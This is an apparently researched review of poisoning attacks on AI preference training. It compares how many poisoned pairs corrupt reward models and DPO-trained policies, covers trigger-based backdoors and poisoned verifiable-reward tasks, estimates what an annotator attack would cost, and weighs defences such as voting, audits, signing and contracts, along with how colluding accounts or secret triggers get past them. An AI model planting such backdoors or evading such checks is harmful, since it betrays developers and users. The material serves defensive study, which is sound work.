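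Baumgärtner and colleagues' results hint that the share of poisoned data is not decisive in how much a reward model is corrupted. The attacker's share was 1% in one dataset and 4.6% in the other, but on both, poisoned reward models favored the desired tone 92% of the time, compared with about half the time for clean ones. The comparison is far from a controlled test, since the datasets contain different kinds of text and both attacks were already close to the maximum score.

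These findings may be consistent with each other if the effect of the poison depends on how much honest data contradicts it. When an attacker wants longer answers, honest pairs throughout the dataset contradict the poison, and doubling the dataset doubles their number. Honest pairs don't contradict poison tied to a secret word, however many the developer adds. The share of poisoned pairs would then matter for broad changes, and their number would matter for triggers and obscure topics. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would take an experiment that holds 212 triggered pairs fixed while the honest data grows from 42,500 pairs to a million.

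Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned models on poisoned examples that had little or no effect by themselves. In one experiment, the attacker wanted the model to answer in German, but a model trained only on the poisoned examples never did. Once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind, the backdoor appeared, and it grew stronger as they added more. When they held the total size of the dataset constant, the effect was strongest at intermediate shares of poison and almost disappeared when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

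The proposed explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples can learn to associate the unwanted behaviour with the task as a whole instead of with the trigger. Clean examples of the same task prevent this because the trigger is then the obvious difference between the clean and poisoned examples. Unrelated clean data weakened the effect without removing it.

Preference data would supply this contrast automatically, because a poisoned dataset also contains thousands of honest pairs on similar prompts without the trigger. This may partly explain why Rando and Tramèr's reward models behaved so differently with and without the secret word. But *Homeopathic Learning* concerns fine-tuning, and it doesn't establish that adding honest pairs strengthens every attack on a reward model. A safer conclusion is that developers can't rely on extra clean data for protection.

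The effect of a fixed number of poisoned examples can depend heavily on which examples are poisoned. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), which fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, this choice moved the attack success rate between 3% and 80%. Most experiments use randomly chosen examples, so they may underestimate what a skilled attacker could do. Rando and Tramèr found no such gain from careful selection, but they tried only two simple rules for choosing examples.

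### What the work would cost an annotator

The labour involved shows why the answer matters. If an annotator writes prompts and completes 40 pairs in an eight-hour day, each pair takes 12 minutes.

| Dataset | Poisoned share | Poisoned pairs | Days for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42,500 pairs | 0.5% | 212 | about 5 |
| 42,500 pairs | 5% | 2,125 | about 53 |
| 1 million pairs | 0.5% | 5,000 | 125 |
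| 1 million pairs | 5% | 50,000 | 1,250 |
| 1 million pairs | 0.02%, if the count is what matters | 212 | about 5 |

The vendor would pay the attacker for all of this time. The estimates depend on the assumed pace, and someone who completed 400 pairs a day would need a tenth of the time.

At 40 pairs a day, 500 annotators would take 50 working days to produce a million pairs. Each would contribute 2,000 pairs, or 0.2% of the data. If an attack depends on the number of poisoned pairs, one hostile annotator could supply the 212 pairs within six working days. If it depends on their share of the data, three annotators would have to work together to reach 0.5%, and 25 to reach 5%.

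Annotators who can't write their own prompts face a much harder task. If one prompt in a hundred suits the attack, an annotator would have to work through about 21,200 pairs to find 212, which would take 530 days. During the 50-day project, they could expect to see only 20 suitable pairs. The estimates assume that each pair gets one label, and having several people label each pair would make the attack harder still.

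An attacker who publishes a dataset avoids almost all the labour. Baumgärtner and colleagues had PaLM 2 write the slanted answers, sampling eight versions for each prompt and keeping one. When a language model writes the answers, producing 3,500 pairs takes little more effort than producing 212.

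## Testing whether the corruption reaches the finished model

Users interact only with the policy, not with the reward model used to train it. Rando and Tramèr corrupted their reward models with a few hundred poisoned pairs, but the finished chatbots were as safe as before. Changing the chatbots took about ten times as many pairs. In June 2026, Sanderson and colleagues reported that poisoning the reward model at that higher rate had almost no effect on the policy unless they had also poisoned an earlier stage of training.

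### Why the policy may not follow the reward model

PPO learns only from answers that the policy writes during training. This can protect a developer, because a poisoned reward model can reward harmful answers only if the policy writes them. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 212 of 42,500 pairs, and the developer reuses all the prompts for reinforcement learning, with one answer to each. If the policy initially complies with one harmful request in a hundred, it will write about two harmful answers to the 212 prompts that contain the trigger. With 2,125 poisoned pairs, it will write about 21. If it initially complies only once in a thousand, even 2,125 triggered prompts will produce about two.

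The other 40,000 or so prompts push the policy the opposite way. Many contain harmful requests without the trigger, and the reward model still favours safe answers to those. A policy that learns to refuse them will tend to refuse triggered requests too, because the trigger is a small part of the text. But each harmful answer that earns a high score makes the next one more likely. An attack could therefore fail almost completely at one poisoning rate and work well at a slightly higher one.

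The trigger also has to appear in the prompts used for reinforcement learning. If it doesn't, the poisoned reward model scores every answer normally and the policy can't learn the backdoor. OpenAI took all of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning prompts from customers, so a labeler who wrote a secret word into prompts could have corrupted the reward model without the word ever appearing in the policy's training. To get the word into those prompts, the labeler would also have needed a customer account. An attacker promoting a brand doesn't have this problem, since the subject comes up in ordinary prompts, but the policy must still sometimes mention the brand before training can reward it.

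A policy's behaviour cannot be calculated from the reward model's errors alone, because it also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the penalty for drifting from the starting model and the kind of policy. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* shows that flipped labels affect a reward model's training in much the same way as they affect DPO, but it gives no guarantee about the resulting policy.

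### Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold

To save compute, Rando and Tramèr used only their 7-billion-parameter reward models to train policies of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They gave each finished policy 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger. They then removed the trigger from the prompts and scored the answers with a clean reward model, so the trigger could not directly affect the scores.

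The backdoor appeared in both policies at a poisoning rate of 5% and was stronger at 10%. It did not appear at 4%, although the reward model was almost as corrupt, with 30% accuracy on triggered prompts compared with 28% at 5%. The extra poison also gave the policy more triggered prompts to learn from, which may explain why the backdoor appeared at 5%, but the exact threshold could easily vary between training runs.

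A poisoning rate of 3% was enough when PPO went through the prompts twice, though the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. It was also enough when the attacker poisoned only conversations about murder. That backdoor worked well on murder and poorly on other harmful topics.

Rando and Tramèr take the two-pass result as a sign that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts the policy sees. Two passes at 3% contain about 2,550 triggered prompts, more than the 2,125 in one pass at 5%, yet the result was weaker. But the reward model was also less corrupt at 3%, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the policy's exposure from the effect of the quality of the rewards.

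The policies' average scores on prompts without the trigger held steady, which would help an attacker stay hidden. However, in several of the printed examples, the policies trained with 10% poison answered untriggered prompts with only an ellipsis. An ellipsis may well score as harmless, but a person trying out the chatbot would notice.

The whole result assumes that the developer reuses the reward model's prompts for PPO, as in Anthropic's 2022 setup, which Rando and Tramèr copied.

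### Poisoning two stages at once

Sanderson and colleagues asked what happens when an attacker poisons SFT data, preference data or both. They tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

For SFT they used 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. To poison an example, they added the trigger, an ordinary English sentence, to a harmful request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Their SFT poisoning rates are percentages of the 4,500 refusals, so 2% is 90 examples and 0.5% is about 22.

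The researchers used the same Anthropic harmlessness set as Rando and Tramèr. They poisoned pairs by adding the trigger and flipping the label, then reused the poisoned prompts for PPO. They measured the attack success rate by inspecting the finished policy's answers to 250 held-out harmful requests. They also scored the answers with a clean reward model, because the success rate counts vague and detailed harmful answers equally.

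| Poisoned stage | Training that followed SFT | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 2% | None | Over 90% |
| SFT, 2% | PPO with a clean reward model | Near zero |
| Reward model, 5% | PPO | Near zero |
| SFT, 2%, and reward model, 5% | PPO | High in the larger models, near zero in Qwen3 1.7B |
| SFT, up to 4% | Clean DPO | 0% |
| DPO pairs, 1.5% | DPO | 92.8% |
| DPO pairs, 2% | DPO | 100% |
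| SFT, 0.5%, and DPO pairs, 1% | DPO | 100% |
| SFT, 2%, and DPO pairs, 0.5% | DPO | 60.8% |

The PPO results match the earlier calculation. Poisoned SFT data teaches the policy to write harmful answers after the trigger, and the poisoned reward model then rewards them. If only the reward model is poisoned, the policy hardly ever writes a harmful answer for it to reward. If only the SFT data is poisoned, PPO trains the policy to stop writing them. With 5% of the reward model's training pairs poisoned, about 22 poisoned SFT examples were enough to make Llama 3 8B's answers score differently with and without the trigger.

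The reward-model-only result is harder to interpret because of an inconsistency in the paper. The grid of attack success rates behind the result is labeled Qwen3 1.7B and shows the combined attack largely working, but the text describes that model as entirely resistant to the combined attack. The label is probably wrong. Separate results for Llama 3 8B also support the reward-model-only result, since triggered answers scored differently from untriggered ones only when the researchers had poisoned both stages.

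In Sanderson and colleagues' three-stage experiment, a clean stage between two poisoned ones gave real protection, at least in the two 8-billion-parameter models tested. They planted a backdoor in SFT, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a reward model trained on 5% poison. The backdoor largely failed to return. When the attacker poisoned the DPO stage instead of SFT, the backdoor lasted into PPO. These results count against their conclusion that clean preference training only deactivates an SFT backdoor, which later poison can bring back. Their two-stage experiments don't support that conclusion either, because the preference training in the successful attacks was poisoned from the start and never deactivated the backdoor.

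The combined attacks in the table used the same trigger at both stages, although the researchers describe the danger as separate attackers whose efforts add up. When they gave each stage its own trigger, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect after PPO, and the reward model's trigger had a nearly negligible one. The lower poisoning rates in this test (1% and 3%) may be part of the reason. Still, two attackers who poisoned different stages without coordinating would probably gain little from each other.

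A single attacker with access to both stages is a more serious possibility. InstructGPT's labelers worked on both, so one dishonest labeler could have put the same trigger in the SFT answers and the rankings. A developer who buys both kinds of data from one vendor is similarly exposed.

### Why the two PPO studies disagree

Poisoning 5% of the data worked for Rando and Tramèr but failed for Sanderson and colleagues, but the attacks were different. Rando and Tramèr also trained their starting models on the preferred answers from the poisoned pairs, so their successful attacks poisoned both the SFT and the preference data, a combination that Sanderson and colleagues also found to work. The SFT poison did not create a universal backdoor by itself, even at 10%, but it may have made harmful answers after the trigger common enough for PPO to sample and reinforce.

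That doesn't settle the matter, because Rando and Tramèr write in a footnote that they poisoned the SFT data for simplicity and that the attack also works with clean SFT data. They give no figures, so it's unclear how much poison that version needed or how strong the backdoor was. The studies also differ in several other ways.

| | Rando and Tramèr | Sanderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B |
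| SFT data | Preferred answers from Anthropic's pairs | General instructions and 4,500 refusals |
| Trigger | An odd word | An ordinary sentence |
| Main measure | A clean reward model's scores | Inspection of whether answers comply |
| Reward model poison with clean SFT | Works, but no figures | Near-zero success at 5% |

The SFT data may matter most. A model trained on thousands of refusals will rarely comply with a harmful request during PPO. The preferred answers in Anthropic's data are often evasive or confused rather than firm refusals, so a model trained to imitate them may comply more often, giving PPO compliant answers to reinforce.

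The choice of trigger could matter too. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared eight triggers in an attack that used DPO to make models mention Tesla. In Llama 3 8B, an ordinary question as the trigger raised the share of answers mentioning the company by about 6 percentage points, while an odd capitalised word raised it by 97. Rando and Tramèr found that all their triggers corrupted a reward model about equally well, but they tested only odd strings, and an ordinary sentence might have done worse.

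The choice of measure is a weaker explanation. Average scores can show a small shift that a count of compliant answers misses, but Sanderson and colleagues also looked at scores and found no separation when only the reward model was poisoned.

An experiment to settle the disagreement would use one starting model, one set of preference pairs, one trigger and one PPO configuration, and would vary only whether the SFT data and the reward model's data were poisoned. Each of the four combinations needs several runs with different random seeds, scored on both measures of success. Before PPO begins, the researchers should sample perhaps a thousand answers to triggered prompts and count the harmful ones. If the attack succeeds only when that count is above some level, the policy's starting behaviour explains the disagreement. The researchers could test the other main explanations by repeating the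 experiment with an odd word and an ordinary sentence as triggers, and with the trigger left out of the PPO prompts.

Until someone runs this test, a developer using PPO has some reason to think that an attacker who can corrupt only the preference pairs will fail if the poisoning rate is low. Relying on this would be rash if the starting model already complies with harmful requests fairly often.

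### When there is no reward model to get through

DPO trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for the policy to write the desired answer. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, poisoning 2% of the data produced a 100% attack success rate through DPO, while poisoning 5% achieved almost nothing through PPO. Some of that gap may come from differences in the training settings. The researchers set β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, to 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for PPO, and they updated all of the model's weights in DPO but only a small added set in PPO.

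A much-quoted figure for DPO is even lower. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report that poisoning 0.5% of the same Anthropic data is enough, compared with at least 4% for PPO. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of triggered answers from 1 to 5.

The 0.5% figure applies only to carefully selected pairs. The attacker first trains a clean copy of the victim's model on the whole dataset, then poisons the pairs where that copy separates the preferred answer from the rejected one most strongly, since flipping a label has the greatest effect on an obvious case. The ratings below are for Llama 2.

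| Poisoned pairs | Harm rating after 2 passes | Harm rating after 5 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, random | 1.99 | 2.26 |
| 0.5%, selected | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 4%, random | 2.45 | 3.43 |
| 4%, selected | 4.18 | 4.24 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues report that when poisoned pairs are chosen at random, an attack on DPO needs to corrupt 4–5% of the data, about the same as for PPO. When the pairs were deliberately selected, poisoning 0.5% of the data did as much harm after five training passes as poisoning 4% at random, but it did hardly any after two.

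Like the search for the most efficient label flips, this selection requires the full dataset, which an annotator doesn't have. It also requires a model similar to the victim's, because the best pairs for one model are often not the best for another. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, but Llama 2's selected pairs hardly overlapped with either model's. The results for random pairs are therefore a better guide to what an annotator could do.

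Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried flipping labels without adding a trigger, to make the model harmful on every prompt. They had to flip labels on about 25% of the data when they selected which examples to poison and about 50% when they didn't, which they call impractical. In their other tests, a smaller β made the backdoor stronger, as expected, because it gives the model more freedom to move away from its starting point.

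### How much the result varies between models

Fu and colleagues put 22 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, through clean SFT and then trained them with DPO on poisoned preference pairs. In one attack, 3% of the pairs contained a trigger and a preferred answer that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They then measured how much more often the finished model mentioned the target when the trigger was present.

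After poisoning, the average increase in how often a model mentioned its target ranged from less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. The increase could also vary widely between targets in the same model. In Llama 2 7B, it was 96 points for Trump but only 4 for Tesla. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase rose from 8 points in the smallest model to 78 in the 14-billion-parameter version, then fell to 54 in the largest.

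Because the results vary this much, one successful or failed attack does not reliably predict how a different model would react. To find out, a developer has to poison a copy of that model and test it.

Fu and colleagues found that the logarithm of the mention rate rises roughly linearly with the poisoning rate. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mention rate by about four. The clean model mentions Tesla in about 0.06% of answers, so 0.5% poison would raise this to only about 0.12%. This suggests that a little poison has a small effect, contrary to the paper's conclusion that even a minimal amount can change a model substantially. The multiplier is doubtful, however, because the corresponding curve for Qwen-1.5-14B predicts a mention rate of about 6% at 3% poison, but the measured rate was 65%.

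The poison was much more effective in SFT data than in preference pairs. The average increase went from 4 points to 86 in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and from 43 to 95 in Llama 3 8B. SFT trains a model to write the attacker's answer, whereas DPO only trains it to favour that answer over another. This difference may also explain why the models in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* seldom acted on the false preference they had learned.

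Results are similar when the poisoned data comes from user feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* repeated its main attack with DPO instead of KTO, and the planted facts appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of free-form ones. It describes the effect as comparable to KTO's, although KTO's multiple-choice figure was 51%. The two multiple-choice figures may not share a baseline, but 5% of free-form answers is still a modest result for an attacker who supplied a tenth of the data.

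### What theory predicts about DPO and RLHF

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) compare the methods mathematically in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. Their attacker has a complete target policy in mind, and they analyze how many preference pairs the attacker must add under each method for training to produce something close to it.

To make the problem solvable, they assume that scores and log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features of the text. They also assume that the attacker knows everything about the training setup and can construct a pair with any desired difference in features. For DPO, they prove that the number of added pairs must be at least roughly

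(λ / 0.28) · (D − √ε)² − n

Here D is the distance between the target policy's parameters and the starting model's, ε is how far the result may miss the target, n is the number of honest pairs already in the dataset, and λ is the strength of a penalty on moving the parameters. The minimum grows with the square of the distance, so radical changes need many more poisoned pairs. For RLHF, the paper instead proves an upper limit, a number of poisoned pairs that is always enough, which grows in proportion to n.

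Nika and colleagues conclude that the further the target is from the starting model, the less susceptible DPO becomes to poisoning relative to RLHF. This seems to contradict the experiments, where DPO was easier to poison.

The theory's assumptions explain most of the contradiction. The theory assumes that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for whatever reward model it gets, but the attack on PPO most likely failed in practice because the policy never tried the rewarded answer. The lower bound for DPO can also be negative, in which case it rules out nothing. With λ = 1 and 42,500 honest pairs, for example, it is negative until D exceeds about 109. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the result needs a distant target or a small dataset. It is a reason not to assume that DPO is always weaker, but developers can't use it to choose between the methods.

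### Rewards that don't come from preferences

Large developers rarely publish how much of their training relies on learned preferences, so any percentage for 2025 or 2026 would be a guess. But OpenAI and Meta were training on user ratings in 2025, and OpenAI was still paying contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies in 2026. Verifiable rewards can replace preferences only where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code.

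Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for training on verifiable rewards. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program scores each one as right or wrong. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This method doesn't use pairwise comparisons, so there are no preference labels to flip.

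An attacker can still poison the prompts. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned tasks to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 mathematics, science and coding problems, without changing the checking program. Each poisoned task combined a checkable problem with a harmful request so that the model got no reward if it refused. In Llama 3 8B trained on mathematics, the attack success rate with the trigger was 76%, against 11% after clean training. Accuracy on ordinary problems hardly changed.

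This attack avoids the difficulty that protects PPO. Guo and colleagues found that safety-trained models still produce some harmful answers if sampled often enough. Their training setup sampled eight answers per prompt and made five passes through the data, which gives 8,000 attempts on 200 poisoned tasks. A model that complied once in a hundred attempts would produce about 80 harmful answers, each of which could earn a reward. Verifiable rewards therefore remove one kind of poisoning, but the training data can still be poisoned in other ways.

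Rewards computed by a program may also be poor at removing an existing backdoor. Clean preference training worked against Sanderson and colleagues' SFT backdoor because it penalised harmful answers, which a program that checks arithmetic does not do. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* shows that clean reinforcement learning can even strengthen a suitably designed backdoor.

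For tasks that no program can check, a developer can ask a language model to score answers against written criteria, such as "cites the relevant law" or "admits uncertainty". This removes preference pairs from that stage, but an AI judge is open to the same tampering as an AI labeler. A judge that learned from poisoned preference pairs would behave like a poisoned reward model. Using written criteria also lets more people alter the training data. If contractors write separate criteria for thousands of tasks, each controls a batch of training records, much as an annotator controls labels.

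None of the poisoning experiments above used an AI judge to supply rewards, so these risks are inferences from how such training works. The policy would still have to write the favoured answer before a corrupt judge could reward it. But a criterion can make that easier than a label does, because it can favour something the policy already does fairly often, like recommending a product by name.

Decentralised training, in which untrusted machines write the answers, is an exception because an attacker's machine can write the unwanted text itself instead of relying on the policy to produce it. Sanderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Blagoev and colleagues that poisoned GRPO in this setting. A dishonest participant can submit an answer with a correct result and unwanted text around it. If the program checks only the result, the whole answer earns the reward, and every copy of the model then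 trains on it.

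## Choosing controls on people, vendors and records

A developer can keep some poisoned pairs out of the training set by controlling who writes each part of a pair, how many people judge it, and who can edit it later. Rando and Tramèr assumed that none of these controls were in place, so their results can't show how well the controls work. The case for each control rests mostly on arithmetic and on working out who could get around it.

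### Separating the writer from the judge

A secret-word backdoor is easiest to plant when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers. In a footnote, Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator choose the prompt and another rank the answers. They note that Anthropic's researchers didn't explore this because a single annotator per prompt gave good results.

Suppose honest annotators independently pick the wrong answer 25% of the time. An attacker who both writes and labels triggered prompts can make every label on them wrong. If randomly chosen honest annotators label those prompts instead, only a quarter of the labels are wrong, and the reward model still learns that the safer answer is better. Separating prompt writing from labeling does less against an attacker who wants to promote a brand, because ordinary prompts will mention the brand without the attacker having to write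 them.

The split doesn't require extra judgements, but the second person has to read a conversation that the first already knows. The split fails if the two people are working together or are one person with two accounts. They wouldn't need to communicate, because the trigger shows the accomplice which labels to flip. If the accomplice receives a share x of the triggered pairs and the error rate on the rest is 0.25, the share of wrong labels is x + 0.25(1 − x), which exceeds one half when x exceeds a third. With random assignment, someone holding 40 of 400 accounts would get back only about a tenth of their own prompts. If annotators can pick tasks from a list, the attacker might get back nearly all of them.

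### Adding votes

Repeated labeling means asking several people to judge the same pair and keeping the majority's answer. It works mainly against a labeler who acts alone.

With three honest voters, the final label is wrong when two or three of them err:

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 0.16

If an attacker casts one of the three votes, the label is right only when both honest voters are right, which has a probability of 0.75² ≈ 0.56. The attacker therefore gets the wrong label on about 44% of targeted pairs. The table shows the share of targeted pairs that end up with the wrong label.

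| Votes per pair | Attacker casts none | Attacker casts one | Attacker casts two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 100% | not possible |
| Three | 16% | 44% | 100% |
| Five | 10% | 26% | 58% |

When 44% of the triggered pairs are labelled wrongly, the remaining majority still train the reward model towards the right preference, but only weakly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a large set of similar pairs makes the better answer score higher than the worse one by the natural logarithm of the ratio of right labels to wrong ones. That gap is about 1.7 points when three honest people vote and 0.25 when the attacker replaces one of them. The reward model would still score the safe answer slightly higher, but the policy would get little reward for refusing.

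The 44% also depends on how hard the pairs are. An attacker with one vote in three gets the wrong label on 19% of pairs if honest voters err 10% of the time, and on 58% if they err 35% of the time. The share passes half once the honest error rate exceeds 29%. Voting therefore best protects obvious pairs, where a false label does the most damage to a reward model.

Voting makes errors more likely on pairs where most honest people choose wrongly. If each of three voters has a 60% chance of preferring the attacker's answer, the majority will prefer it 65% of the time. An attacker who writes the answers can cause this by making the planted one more polished, so repeated labeling would do little to stop someone who adds well-written praise for a company.

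Two extra votes on each of 42,500 pairs would cost $85,000 at a dollar per judgement, and on a million pairs they would cost $2 million. A developer can save about a fifth of the total labeling cost by asking for a third vote only when the first two disagree. If 25% of votes are wrong, the first two disagree on 37.5% of pairs, so the average is about 2.4 votes per pair, and the final labels are the same as with three. A developer can also save money by collecting three votes only on safety questions, or on other subjects where a wrong preference would do serious harm.

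### How a vote fails

If one person runs two of the three accounts that label a pair, that person decides the label. The vote can then make a false label look well supported, because the record shows two apparently independent people agreeing. As calculated earlier, someone with 40 of 400 accounts would hold a majority on only about 3% of randomly assigned pairs. The danger is greater if workers can choose their own tasks, or if the attacker is the manager who assigns tasks.

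Voting also can't protect a label from later changes. Three honest people may agree that answer A is better, but anyone who can edit the stored result can still record B as the winner. This attacker gets the wrong label on every targeted pair, however many people voted. Storing each person's vote with the final label helps, because a program can recount the votes before training, and an intruder would have to alter those as well.

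The calculation assumes that honest annotators make independent mistakes. If two of them secretly consult the same chatbot, they may err on the same pairs. An attacker casting the third vote then loses the advantage, because the other two votes never split. But the error rate stays at 25% instead of falling to 16%, and anyone who can influence the chatbot controls two votes. A developer who adds cheap AI voters should therefore avoid taking a majority of the votes from one model.

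### Limiting and auditing each annotator

Capping each annotator's share of the data limits the damage one person can do, but the cap has to be very low if a fixed number of poisoned pairs can corrupt a reward model regardless of dataset size. In a dataset of a million pairs, a 0.1% cap still allows 1,000 pairs per person, nearly five times the 212 that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward models. Keeping everyone below 212 would take more than 4,700 annotators, which would increase the number of people able to add poisoned pairs.

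Limiting how many pairs each annotator can label on one topic is less disruptive. With a limit of 20, an attacker who wants to label 212 pairs on a topic needs 11 accounts. That makes it harder to promote an obscure brand, but an attack that uses a secret word can avoid the limit because the word can appear in prompts on any topic.

Developers who combine public datasets can apply the same idea to sources. A rule limiting any single labeler, human or AI, to 20% of the labels would have ruled out Skywork's dataset, where one reward model supplied 73%. The drawback is that developers have to discard useful data or pay for replacements.

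Audit items are pairs whose correct label the developer already knows, mixed in with ordinary work. Suppose an annotator has to get at least 16 of 20 easy ones right. Someone guessing at random passes about once in 170 attempts, while someone who gets 95% of easy items right passes almost every time. The contractor who sometimes picked the worst response on purpose would risk being caught. An attacker who flips labels only when a secret word appears would pass as easily as an honest annotator, because the developer doesn't know which word to put in the audit items. Audits on brands or political subjects have a better chance of catching an attacker, since the developer can guess some likely targets.

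When annotators write their own prompts, the developer can't insert audit items and has to ask someone else to relabel a sample. Suppose an attacker poisons 212 of their 2,000 pairs and a reviewer relabels 100 chosen at random. The reviewer would disagree with the attacker on about 41 or 42 of the 100, while two honest people would disagree on about 37 or 38. Nobody could identify the attacker from this result, because chance alone typically moves the count by about five.

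However, around 11 of the reviewed pairs would contain the secret word, and an alert reviewer might ask why it keeps appearing. Harmful content would not be a clue because, as Rando and Tramèr point out, developers expect harmful prompts in data they collect to teach models to refuse.

### Checking identities

Most controls on annotators assume that each account belongs to a different person. Checking identity documents makes it harder to open many accounts and helps a vendor keep out people it has already banned. It doesn't stop someone who poisons data from a single account under their real identity, and a check at sign-up misses anyone who rents an account from its verified owner. Repeating the check at unpredictable times during work would catch some renters, though an owner who shares the pay may be willing to pass it for them.

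Identity checks intrude on annotators' privacy and leave the vendor holding thousands of identity documents. Hackers claimed to have taken such documents from Mercor. A developer that wants fewer rented accounts could also ask whether its vendor pays annotators in some countries much more than in others, because those pay gaps make renting an account worthwhile.

### Protecting stored records

Restricting access protects against people who don't label pairs themselves but can edit the labels, such as engineers, vendor managers and intruders with stolen logins. The developer gives each job only the permissions it needs, logs every change and requires a second person to approve edits to finished labels. The approval step slows down legitimate corrections, and it fails if the two people collude or if one administrator can grant permission both to edit and to approve. Access restrictions also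 can't stop annotators from entering poisoned labels, because entering labels is their job.

Signatures can reveal changes that access rules failed to prevent. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single label in the file produces a different hash. A digital signature also ties the file to a secret key, so others can check who approved that exact version.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends both. The US National Security Agency wrote it with other security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain. They name RLHF data among the datasets that organisations should sign. Their procedure, applied to preference pairs, works roughly like this:

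1. The organisation signs the original dataset.
2. Anyone who makes a later revision signs it.
3. A ledger that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones keeps the history.
4. The organisation checks the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, it aborts the run and audits the whole database.

Computing the hashes takes very little work. It takes more work to manage the keys and record every legitimate edit, including routine ones such as removing personal details. A false alarm could also delay an expensive training run.

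A signature can reveal only changes made after signing. If a vendor signs a dataset on delivery, the signature can't reveal that one of its managers changed labels the day before. Signing each vote as the annotator submits it makes most such changes detectable, but a dishonest annotator's false label still gets a valid signature. Someone who steals a signing key can also approve false records. Signing the data doesn't protect the program that loads it, which needs its own signature.

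For public data, the NSA and its partners advise curators to publish hashes and downloaders to discard anything that doesn't match. That would expose a file altered after its creator published it. But reformatting a dataset, as RLHFlow did, changes its hash, and the new hash can't show whether a few labels were flipped along the way. To rule that out, a developer would have to repeat the reformatting from the original or compare the two versions pair by pair.

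### Putting terms in a vendor's contract

A contract can require annotators to work on the developer's own platform so that labels stay out of the vendor's database. It can also prohibit undisclosed subcontracting, allow inspections, set a deadline for reporting breaches, and, after a breach, require the vendor to report whether anyone altered data. That last term would have been useful after the Mercor breach.

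Such terms may raise the price, and a small developer may not have the bargaining power to get them. The terms also depend on the vendor knowing what happened. The NSA and its partners say data users should strongly consider requiring suppliers to certify that their systems are free from known compromised data, but a vendor who has never looked for a backdoor could truthfully sign that certification.

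### Government advice

The joint guidance is advice rather than law, and is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It gives no figures on what signing costs or how many organisations do it. The guidance is therefore good evidence of what security agencies think developers should do, but it provides no evidence that any AI company does it.

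Some of the advice applies well to preference data. The NSA and its partners want organisations to hold user feedback that enters a model to the same security standards as other training data. Practice can fall far short of this, as with Meta's largely unfiltered data on heart reactions.

Two other recommendations are poorly suited to preference poisoning. The first is to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are only a few. Souly and colleagues found that a hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data had little effect on their backdoor. The second is a rule of thumb that gradual changes in the data a system receives are ordinary drift, while abrupt, dramatic ones suggest an attack, but a backdoor may cause no noticeable change.

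The US standards agency, NIST, also covers poisoning in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its 2025 taxonomy of attacks and defences. NIST describes the document as "voluntary guidance" and intends it partly to give AI and security specialists a common vocabulary. A shared definition of poisoning can help a developer write a clearer contract.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring and credit decisions, to take measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

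That duty does not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the main deadline for the eight categories of use in the Act's Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The remaining high-risk systems have until August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, likewise says the Act is expected to take full effect in 2028.

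According to Mills, the delay leaves the Annex III obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight unchanged. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the reforms "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that they mostly give the EU more time.

Even after 2027, the article may not apply to the people who could do the most about a poisoned reward model. A company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model will have to meet the duty for its tool, but it probably can't inspect the preference pairs used in training the model. It can test the finished product and ask the model's developer for assurances.

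Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate legal obligations. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of several such laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU rules for general-purpose models. The company has to document how it handles very large risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It currently recognises four kinds: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. A backdoor that unlocks help with weapons could fall under this definition, but a reward model that slightly favours one brand almost certainly wouldn't.

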